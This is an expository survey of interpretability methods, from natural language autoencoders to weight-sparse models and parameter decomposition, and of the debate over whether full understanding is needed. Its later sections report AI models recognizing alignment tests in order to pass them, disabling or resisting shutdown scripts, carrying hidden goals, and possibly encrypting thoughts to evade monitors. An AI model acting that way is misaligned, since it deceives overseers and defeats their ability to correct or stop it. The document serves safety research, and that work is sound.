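The J-lens can also miss content that is present. It has vectors only for single tokens, so concepts that take several words may not show up. Swapping small numbers between different kinds of question often failed, and the researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that the number words don't match. The results are also mostly unreadable in the first third of the model, where Haiku builds its character count, and the lens may fail to pick up content there.

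### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is not limited to single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the residual stream and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

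$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{x} .$$

The researchers train both models together by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer $\hat{x}$ is to $x$. This method needs no examples of correct descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions are unhelpful at first but become more informative as the reconstructions improve.

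An NLA is meant to describe the whole activation, not just the part the model is ready to put into words. How much it captures depends on how well the reconstruction works. BestHub's *How Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Open the LLM Black Box* reports that the reconstruction captures 60% to 80% of the variance, but this figure is provisional because the article is a second-hand summary.

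A description can be partly false and still produce a good reconstruction. For example, the verbalizer might describe an activation from a bread recipe as "a recipe for rosemary bread" when the model represents the recipe but not the rosemary. The reconstruction could still be close, because the invented detail changes it only slightly. The verbalizer and reconstructor could also come to use words differently from people, since the reward depends on whether the reconstructor can decode the text, not on whether a person would understand it correctly.

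Such a description is hard to prove false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. This is probably wrong, but the model might conceivably represent something about dogs at that point, so the article calls the description implausible instead of false. A more serious problem in practice is that a description that fits the text will seem right even if the verbalizer guessed it from a few clues in the activation.

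Activation oracles, a method from December 2025, answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Researchers train a language model on activations paired with questions and known answers, then ask it about new activations. An oracle doesn't reconstruct the activation, so there is no natural way to measure how much of the variance its answers explain. It also reveals only what someone thinks to ask about. The training rewards correct answers, whether or not the original model uses the information behind them. For instance, if an activation shows that a text is in Spanish, an oracle might correctly infer that the next sentence will be in Spanish, even if the original model never represented that prediction. The J-lens paper warns that methods that produce free text, including oracles and NLAs, have a greater risk of inventing content than the J-lens, which produces single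 words.

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by the evidence they need. Evidence that information is present in an activation supports only a weak claim. To show that the model uses the information, researchers must change it and measure the effect on behaviour. An NLA could in principle help with this test. Someone could edit its description, have the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations, and add the difference to the residual stream. If the model's behaviour didn't change, the original description might still be accurate, just as "Spanish" was accurate on the prompts where swapping it had no effect.

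## Models and weights made sparse so that they can be explained

Researchers use SAEs, the J-lens and NLAs to find better descriptions of what a trained model computes, without changing the model. They can instead change the model, or rewrite its weights, so that fewer parts interact. This can make explanations much simpler, but those explanations may not apply to the original model.

### Training with most weights at zero

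In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the share of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if it becomes useful. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

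One can rotate a dense model's residual stream without changing what the model does, but rotating a sparse model's stream would fill its matrices with nonzero weights. Sparse training therefore favours particular coordinates. In the circuits that Gao and colleagues examined, single coordinates and neurons often matched simple concepts.

Sparse weights also remove most of the interference that made virtual weights between transcoder features hard to read. Leo Gao's post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes this as the method's big advantage, because two units with no weight between them don't interact directly.

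To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. A node of the circuit is a neuron, one coordinate of a head's query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node, penalizing both wrong answers and the number of nodes left on. A node that is switched off is fixed at its average activation over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means the right token typically gets a probability of about 86%.

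The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model could not easily do the task without them.

### How a sparse model closes a string

One of these circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works as follows:

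1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Each writes its value to the residual stream.
2. In layer 10, an attention head reads the first neuron's value as its key and the second neuron's value as its value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant, so its attention score is high only at the opening mark.
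4. The head copies the positive or negative value from there to the last token, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

Suppose the score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The softmax then gives the mark $e^5/(e^5+10)$, or 94% of the attention. The explanation covers the attention pattern as well as what the head copies, and leaves no error node. But this case is easy because the query never changes and only one coordinate of the key matters.

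The two neurons and the head's key and value coordinates have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and 32 of those edges are not part of this circuit. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across the full range of training text.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as tokens are added, even if the number of open brackets stays the same. Two open brackets in ten tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, the same as one in 20. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list twice. The failure on long lists also appeared in dense models of similar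 ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

In a third circuit, one head copies a variable's name to where the program assigns its value, and a later head uses that name as a key to find the value. This is K-composition, which induction heads also use, and the researchers traced it through seven attention coordinates.

Each of the three circuits took one researcher about a day of work, and the researchers chose the tasks because they looked simple. The bracket circuit's six main coordinates have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the description add another 1,217. Tracing such a circuit without a task to guide the search would be difficult.

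### The cost, and a bridge to dense models

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. For a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Wider models improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

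The circuits therefore explain a different model from the ones people use. To connect the two kinds of model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates activations between the two models in both directions. They trained the system so that a run could switch models at a bridge and still give the dense model's predictions.

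They then changed one coordinate in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. Changing the coordinate for quotation mark type sharply raised the dense model's probability of a single mark after a string that had opened with a double one. In another test, changing a coordinate that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These tests show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that represents the same property, but not that the dense model computes this property through the same steps. Training rewarded the two models for being interchangeable at the bridges, so some agreement is expected.

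### When pruning finds a circuit the model doesn't use

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and these circuits looked easy to interpret. But several of the circuits didn't match what the model did before pruning.

One circuit chose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. In the full model, the circuit's attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all of the head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right answer because its value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A reader of this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, although the head's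 attention does find it in the full model.

Drori also pruned the model for a nonsense task, in which it had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the normal pronoun task. Pruning can therefore produce a small, accurate circuit for a task the model never learned.

A third test used prompts with two names, where "him" or "her" should match the gender of the first. Drori pruned only on prompts whose names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the circuits from those runs failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

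This is strong evidence against the pruning method but not against sparse training. Drori had also replaced inactive nodes with zeros instead of the averages that Gao and colleagues used, because zeros gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. The bracket circuit has better support than these circuits because its predictions held for the whole model on inputs not used for pruning.

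In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested that this happens because a search that can switch off many nodes in a large graph can remove important nodes whose effects cancel each other, until almost any answer comes out. The researcher recommended switching off random or deliberately damaging combinations of nodes instead.

### What single weights do

Like an attention head, a weight that serves one task may do something else on other text, so the Weightpedia project tries to explain individual weights on all kinds of text. Lin and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the project's standard was whether someone could write a short program that predicts when a weight matters.

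Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated the search for explanations of individual weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write roughly 100 candidate programs. Each program takes the text as input and predicts whether the weight matters at a given token.

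They scored a program by removing the weight, then restoring it only at the tokens where the program predicts it matters, and separately only at the other tokens. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it at the selected tokens reduces the increase to 0.001, the program recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it at the other tokens reduces the increase only to 0.009, those tokens account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A weight passes if its best program scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all tokens.

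They applied this to nonzero MLP weights in four models. The strictest test, in the last column, requires a reliably high average score on ten new text samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

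The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. Changing the language model shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

It can help to look at weights instead of neurons. For example, one neuron responds to numbers in general, but its nine nonzero input weights matter in different cases, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

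Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much easier to describe, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation, but that majority includes all the weights that are zero. The programs predict only when a weight matters, not what it computes. They rarely use more than two or three neighbouring tokens, so they would miss a weight that matters only inside an open string. The table excludes attention weights.

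### Removing attention between tokens

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the weights dense and removed connections between tokens instead. They fine-tuned existing models, which avoids the cost of training from scratch. Each head gets a gate $z_{ij}$ for every pair of tokens, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

$$P(z_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j), \qquad h(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i} z_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j .$$

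Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Unlike a small softmax weight, a closed gate lets nothing through.

Training minimizes the expected number of open gates on the condition that the model's loss stays below a target $\tau$:

$$\min \sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}\le\tau .$$

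The pressure to close gates increases automatically while the loss is below the target and decreases when the loss is above it. Training also includes a term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. On average, the probability of the right token fell by about 2% in GPT-2 and 5% in OLMo. If the percentages refer to all the pairs a head could use, an average GPT-2 head keeps about five connections in a text of 64 tokens. An average OLMo head keeps slightly more than one per token.

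The sparse models also needed smaller circuits. Reproducing 90% of a model's preference for the right answer took up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components. On a copying task, the remaining heads had the attention pattern of induction heads. The researchers tried replacing components outside the circuit with zeros and with averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. Given Drori's results, the smaller circuit may be the less faithful one.

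The method also helps with attribution graphs. In a dense model, dozens of heads can contribute to one edge between two transcoder features. With sparse attention far fewer do, so it is easier to identify them and study why they attend where they do. Answering that still requires explaining the query and key that each gate depends on.

These circuits belong to the fine-tuned model, which may not work like the original even where the two give the same answers. In a small example, Draye and colleagues trained two transformers to add two-digit numbers, one in the usual way and one with a penalty on attention connections. Both gave the right sum, but the first spread information about each digit over all the tokens, while the second used only a few connections. The penalty changed how the model solved the problem, and fine-tuning a language model could also change how it works.

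### Splitting trained weights into parts

Parameter decomposition doesn't change the trained model. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, few of which should be necessary on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced the stochastic version, SPD, in 2025. It approximates a matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top},$$

where each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that are in superposition.

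A second network estimates each part's importance at each token as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies each part by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, so an essential part ($g_c = 1$) stays at full strength, while an unimportant one ($g_c = 0$) can have any strength from zero to full. Training keeps the model's output close to the original under these random changes and pushes the importance values as low as possible.

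The random strengths expose parts that cancel. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a simple ablation would make both look unimportant. If the first is at 80% strength and the second at 30%, they add 2.4 and subtract 0.9. The logit is then off by 1.5, so SPD would have to mark at least one of them as important.

Researchers have tested these methods on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the methods can recover mechanisms that are in superposition, need several dimensions, or are spread over several neurons, heads or layers. The methods have also found the induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task. These tests show that the methods can find the right parts when the answer is known, but for a language model there is no known answer to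 check the results against.

### A decomposed language model

The same 2026 paper, from a team led by the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The new version, VPD, also searches for the combination of unimportant parts whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. It keeps whatever the parts don't capture as a remainder, so the parts and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights.

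The team decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embeddings. The method used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available parts hardly changed how many the method used, whereas larger transcoders kept adding features. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place.

| Parts in place | Loss |
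|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the important parts alone miss a good deal. The decomposition also breaks down under a search for the most damaging combination of parts labelled unimportant. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps of this search and 25 after 160, so some of these parts matter a great deal in combination. The team doesn't think a decomposition should withstand every possible search, because an unlimited one can exploit random noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

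For attention, the decomposition gives an account similar to QK attribution, but based on parts of the weights instead of SAE features. Apart from a constant factor and the remainder, a head's score is

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{c,\,c'}(v_c\cdot x_i)\;\big(u_c^{\top}R_{i-j}\,u_{c'}\big)\;(v_{c'}\cdot x_j),$$

where $c$ runs over the query parts, $c'$ over the key parts, and $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation that encodes the distance between the two tokens. In the model's second attention layer, 15 query parts and 48 key parts were in use, which gives 720 pairs. The formula includes position, which Kamath and colleagues had to leave out when they explained why Haiku attends from "Sally" to "Aunt".

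One pair in this layer produces the previous-token attention that is spread over several heads. Both parts are important on nearly every token, and they interact strongly only at short distances. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part had no noticeable effect.

Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came before. It pairs with one key part that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". This could help the model distinguish "it is likely" from "he is", which tend to have different continuations. However, the detector is crude and sometimes attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

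The team also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of parts that still gives this answer when all the others are removed, and found six. One path carries the information that "princess" is female forward through attention, and another encodes that "lost" is often followed by a pronoun. With only these six parts, the probability rises to 0.895. But when the team restored other parts in the most damaging combination, it fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for such combinations kept 150 parts, and even then the probability could fall to 0.443. The six-part explanation is easy to read and correctly identifies two strong paths, but it leaves out most of what the answer depends on, including whatever suppresses competing answers.

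A second example involves composition between attention layers. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. One attention layer brings information about the opening bracket to "v". According to the attribution graph, this helps form a query in the next layer that matches opening brackets, which would be Q-composition. Removing the earlier layer's outputs at "v" lowers the probability to 0.015. When everything outside the graph was also removed, the probability stayed at about 1 without those outputs, so testing only the isolated graph would have missed this layer's effect.

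VPD explains the original model's weights, but the explanation is incomplete. The attribution graphs estimate influence from gradients, and you can't use them to compute the model's output, so the team says it has not yet explained the model's computation. It has also studied only a few behaviours of a very small model.

### Sparse factors for a trained matrix

Each part in VPD can read from every coordinate of the residual stream, and training the decomposition takes a lot of text. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, propose a cheaper method, SWD, that rewrites a trained matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

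$$W\approx AB,\qquad \min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2\quad\text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B .$$

Here $h$ is a row of activations that the matrix receives on sample text. Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ form one unit, which reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. An ordinary rank-one part of a 768-by-3,072 matrix can have 3,840 connections, and SWD is meant to leave only a fraction of them. The algorithm alternates between the two factors, improving one while holding the other fixed. A version that uses no text compares $AB$ with $W$ directly.

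The researchers replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 small and in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. SWD matched the accuracy of transcoders and other trained replacements with less than 1% of the text they used. The researchers then ranked the units by their estimated effect on tasks such as IOI, and measured how many they had to keep to preserve the behaviour and how many they had to remove to destroy it. SWD usually needed fewer units and fewer connections than the alternatives. Counting connections favours SWD, which directly limits them, so the result for units is stronger evidence. The researchers compared SWD with a modified version of VPD because the original did not reach the required accuracy on a single matrix.

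Whether SWD explains the original model depends on how many matrices are replaced. When only one is replaced, the substitute is a close approximation and the rest of the model is unchanged. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the small errors added up, so they retrained the nonzero entries to predict text. The resulting model has the same architecture as GPT-2 small, but its weights no longer come only from GPT-2 small.

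A matrix can also have many sparse factorizations, and the one SWD finds depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. Sparse training gives those coordinates a meaning, but SWD has to use whatever coordinates the dense model has.

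## Whether a complete account is worth aiming for

Nobody has yet produced a complete account of a language model, and researchers disagree about whether to keep trying. Two posts from December 2025 set out the opposing positions. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had dropped the goal of complete reverse-engineering and would instead work on whatever seemed most likely to help AGI (artificial general intelligence) go well. A few days later, Leo Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao co-wrote OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, but the post is a personal opinion.

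### The case for full understanding

Gao's first reason is that understanding makes diagnosis easier. Programmers often look for a bug by printing a few values, which gives them little information per run and can mislead them. When they switch to a debugger, they tend to notice at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way with questions that a model's behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is scheming (secretly working against its developers).

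The second reason is that future systems will probably be very different from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working, or at least notice that it is about to fail.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a similar goal, the equivalent of an MRI scan precise enough to fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thinks recent breakthroughs have put the field on the right track.

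The debugger analogy is a good argument for better tools, but a programmer can use a debugger without understanding the whole program. One reader of Gao's post commented that a vision for debugging would look quite different from one for full understanding. The argument about future systems is stronger, and the same reader agreed that many ambitious projects are more likely to carry over to them. But a complete account of one network may not fit the next, since different networks can learn different algorithms for the same task, as happens with modular addition.

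Gao also argues that progress on the ambitious programme can be measured. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and move to harder ones. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that the weight-sparse circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours roughly as complex as IOI, whose 2022 circuit used whole heads of 64 channels each. Gao concedes that this compares an existing model with one built to be interpretable, and that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The next target is an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1.

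### The argument from the unexplained remainder

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the ambitious position as holding that only full understanding can rule out hidden failure modes or deception inside a model. If researchers understand only part of a model and find nothing harmful there, a harmful mechanism may still be in the rest.

An explanation that leaves little of a model's behavior unexplained can still miss a rare mechanism. If it correctly predicts the model's output on 99.99% of prompts, it is wrong on 100 prompts in every million. Those errors could include the effect of a mechanism that acts on only one prompt in a million, such as a response to a secret trigger phrase. Most scores for explanations are averages, so missing a mechanism this rare would hardly change them.

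But a partial search that finds nothing is still evidence. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a model contains a harmful mechanism, and let $c$ be the chance that the search would find it if it were there. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-p\,c}.$$

If the prior probability $p$ of a harmful mechanism is 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 5.3% if the search would catch half of such mechanisms, and to 0.11% if it would catch 99%. A partial account can therefore give evidence against a harmful mechanism even though, as the remainder argument shows, it can't exclude one.

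The main difficulty is estimating $c$. Researchers explain the prominent parts of a model first, and a harmful mechanism may not be prominent, so a completeness score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of finding one. Google DeepMind found that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. The error therefore isn't just interference, which is some evidence that the unexplained part matters.

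Critics of the ambitious programme accept the same premise and conclude that the goal is out of reach. The reader who questioned the debugger analogy considers three versions of it:

- One person understands the whole system. This is impossible, the reader argues, because models absorb too much of the world's detail for anyone to hold.
- A person can answer any particular question, given enough time. But a fully reliable answer still requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it.
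- A person can give answers that are much more robust than those from simpler methods, without proof. Self-repair and negative heads make even this hard in practice, and the reader doubts that it still deserves the name "ambitious".

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a paragraph is too short to capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph were enough, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same work.

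This is a stronger objection to the first version in the list than to the second. People can look up any entry in a large database without memorizing the whole thing. Similarly, a very long explanation of a terabyte-sized model could still be useful if people could search it and trust that it left nothing out. Proof-based work shows how hard it is to establish that trust, since the guarantees became loose even for tiny models.

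### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Neel Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's team, led the 2023 study of modular addition, which is still one of the most complete explanations of any transformer. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, he became more pessimistic about ambitious work in the middle of 2024.

The team spent much of that year on SAEs. They reduced the SAEs' reconstruction error but could not say what a lower, nonzero error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, they expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly didn't. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

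Google DeepMind describe networks as having some legible structure, which determines the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. They think interpretability's successes come from the legible part and that there has been little progress on the tail, which they are willing to ignore or bound. Ignoring it is reasonable when the aim is to find the main cause of a behaviour. Bounding it is much harder, because small effects can combine, as they did against the six-part explanation of "The princess lost".

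A newer obstacle is that much of what matters in current models happens over many tokens. Circuit analysis usually explains one forward pass, a single run of the network that produces one token. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. Even a complete account of every forward pass would not directly show which of the thousands of passes led to the answer.

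Google DeepMind's companion post describes a way to study a model's written reasoning. Researchers restart the model 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compare how often it reaches the right answer in each case. If it succeeded 40 times from before the sentence and 75 times from after it, the sentence would have raised the success rate by 35 percentage points. This method can identify important steps in the reasoning without explaining any of the computation inside the network.

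The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, tests on today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought. Researchers may end up optimizing for the proxy, however. The team itself points out that a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply, argues that pursuing a metric will in practice displace the pursuit of understanding. The team's answer is that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for instance by checking a prediction that follows from an explanation.

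Others worry that the approach discourages breakthroughs. A commenter on the announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They say they are giving up "in a strictly technical sense", but they want ambitious work to continue as one bet among several.

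### An audit that relied on partial understanding

Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, a direction $v$ that they subtracted from the model's activations:

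$$x' = x - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They wanted $v$ to represent the model's awareness that it was being tested. The version that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. With the vector subtracted, the model behaved badly in about 8% of cases.

The researchers showed that the 0% result was misleading with only a direction that changed the model's behaviour. They did not need to know how the model detects a test, which heads carry that information or how it affects the choice of action.

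Subtracting the vector did not establish the true rate of bad behaviour. It suppressed the awareness only partially, so the rate without any awareness could be higher. The vector might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could cause some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind doubt that this happened but call it an important possibility to check.

A second case involved even simpler tools. In a test environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after learning that it would be shut down before it had finished solving a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally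 resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation that held for Gemini cannot be assumed to hold for other models.

### Which safety uses need full coverage

Google DeepMind say they aim for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". They think interpretability is good at producing insights but rarely complete or precise, so they choose uses where gaps are acceptable. The table applies this distinction to several uses.

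| Use | What researchers have to show | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying that a model has no hidden goal | No mechanism for such a goal exists | The whole model, on every relevant input |
| Clearing a model after one suspicious action | Scheming did not cause this action | Everything that contributed to the action |
| Finding a hidden goal | This goal exists and affects behaviour | The mechanism found |
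| Monitoring a model in use | The monitor catches enough harmful actions | Possibly nothing, if its error rates are known |
| Suppressing awareness of tests | The intervention changes the awareness and little else | The direction changed, and its side effects |

Clearing a model after one action falls between the extremes. It requires a negative conclusion, but only about a single case. Attribution graphs are meant to explain single cases, though an error node could still hide the decisive cause.

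Monitoring needs the least explanation of how a model works. A probe can look for signs of deception in activations that the model already computes, so it takes little extra compute. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had become "a big convert to probes". But researchers measure a probe's error rate on test cases, and that rate may not hold in new situations or for a model that conceals what it is doing. One reader of Gao's post raised the extreme case of an AI that encrypts its thoughts, which would leave a monitor nothing to detect.

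In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that current research will not produce a highly reliable way to check superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He recommends combining several defences. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they fail on the same cases. Interpretability can therefore be valuable without being reliable, as long as it fails in different cases from methods based only on behaviour.

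This argument weakens the case for relying on interpretability alone, but a more complete account would still miss fewer cases, and interpretability is the only method in the portfolio that can examine mechanisms that tests fail to trigger.

Pragmatic tests could also help estimate $c$, the chance that a search would find a harmful mechanism. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other teams tried to discover it. Repeating this with many kinds of hidden goal would show how often a method succeeds, but only for planted goals, which may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. In the original experiment, some teams could succeed by searching the training data for suspicious documents, a shortcut that Google DeepMind doubts would work on a real case.

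### AI agents as analysts

The effort a complete account takes depends on who does the work. A researcher spent about a day on one of the simple circuits in the weight-sparse models. At one day per head, one person would need more than 140 working years to cover the 36,000 heads on Neuronpedia, and a head in a dense model can take much longer than a day.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's list of the field's successes included agents that carry out some investigations. In a companion post, the team said it expected AI systems to take over much of the work as they approach human ability, but it was not yet sure which parts.

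The 2026 experiments showed that language models can do parts of this work in bulk by writing programs that describe attention patterns and single weights. Most of the weights still had no reliable explanation, but the success rate depended heavily on which language model did the work, so better language models may explain considerably more. The experiments automated the writing and scoring of many small explanations, but they didn't measure how much work it would take to combine these into an account of a whole model.

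Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as its own research programme, and propose guardrails for it and ways to combine it with human analysis. They list the ambitious and pragmatic programmes separately, and don't consider any programme best for every purpose. Designing models to be interpretable blurs the line between the ambitious and pragmatic programmes, because it is a practical change made in pursuit of full understanding.

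Automation makes the argument about the unexplained remainder harder to settle. If agents produced an explanation too long for anyone to read, people would have to trust the agents' claim that it left out nothing harmful. They could check samples of the work, but a sample, like a partial account, can miss a rare mechanism.
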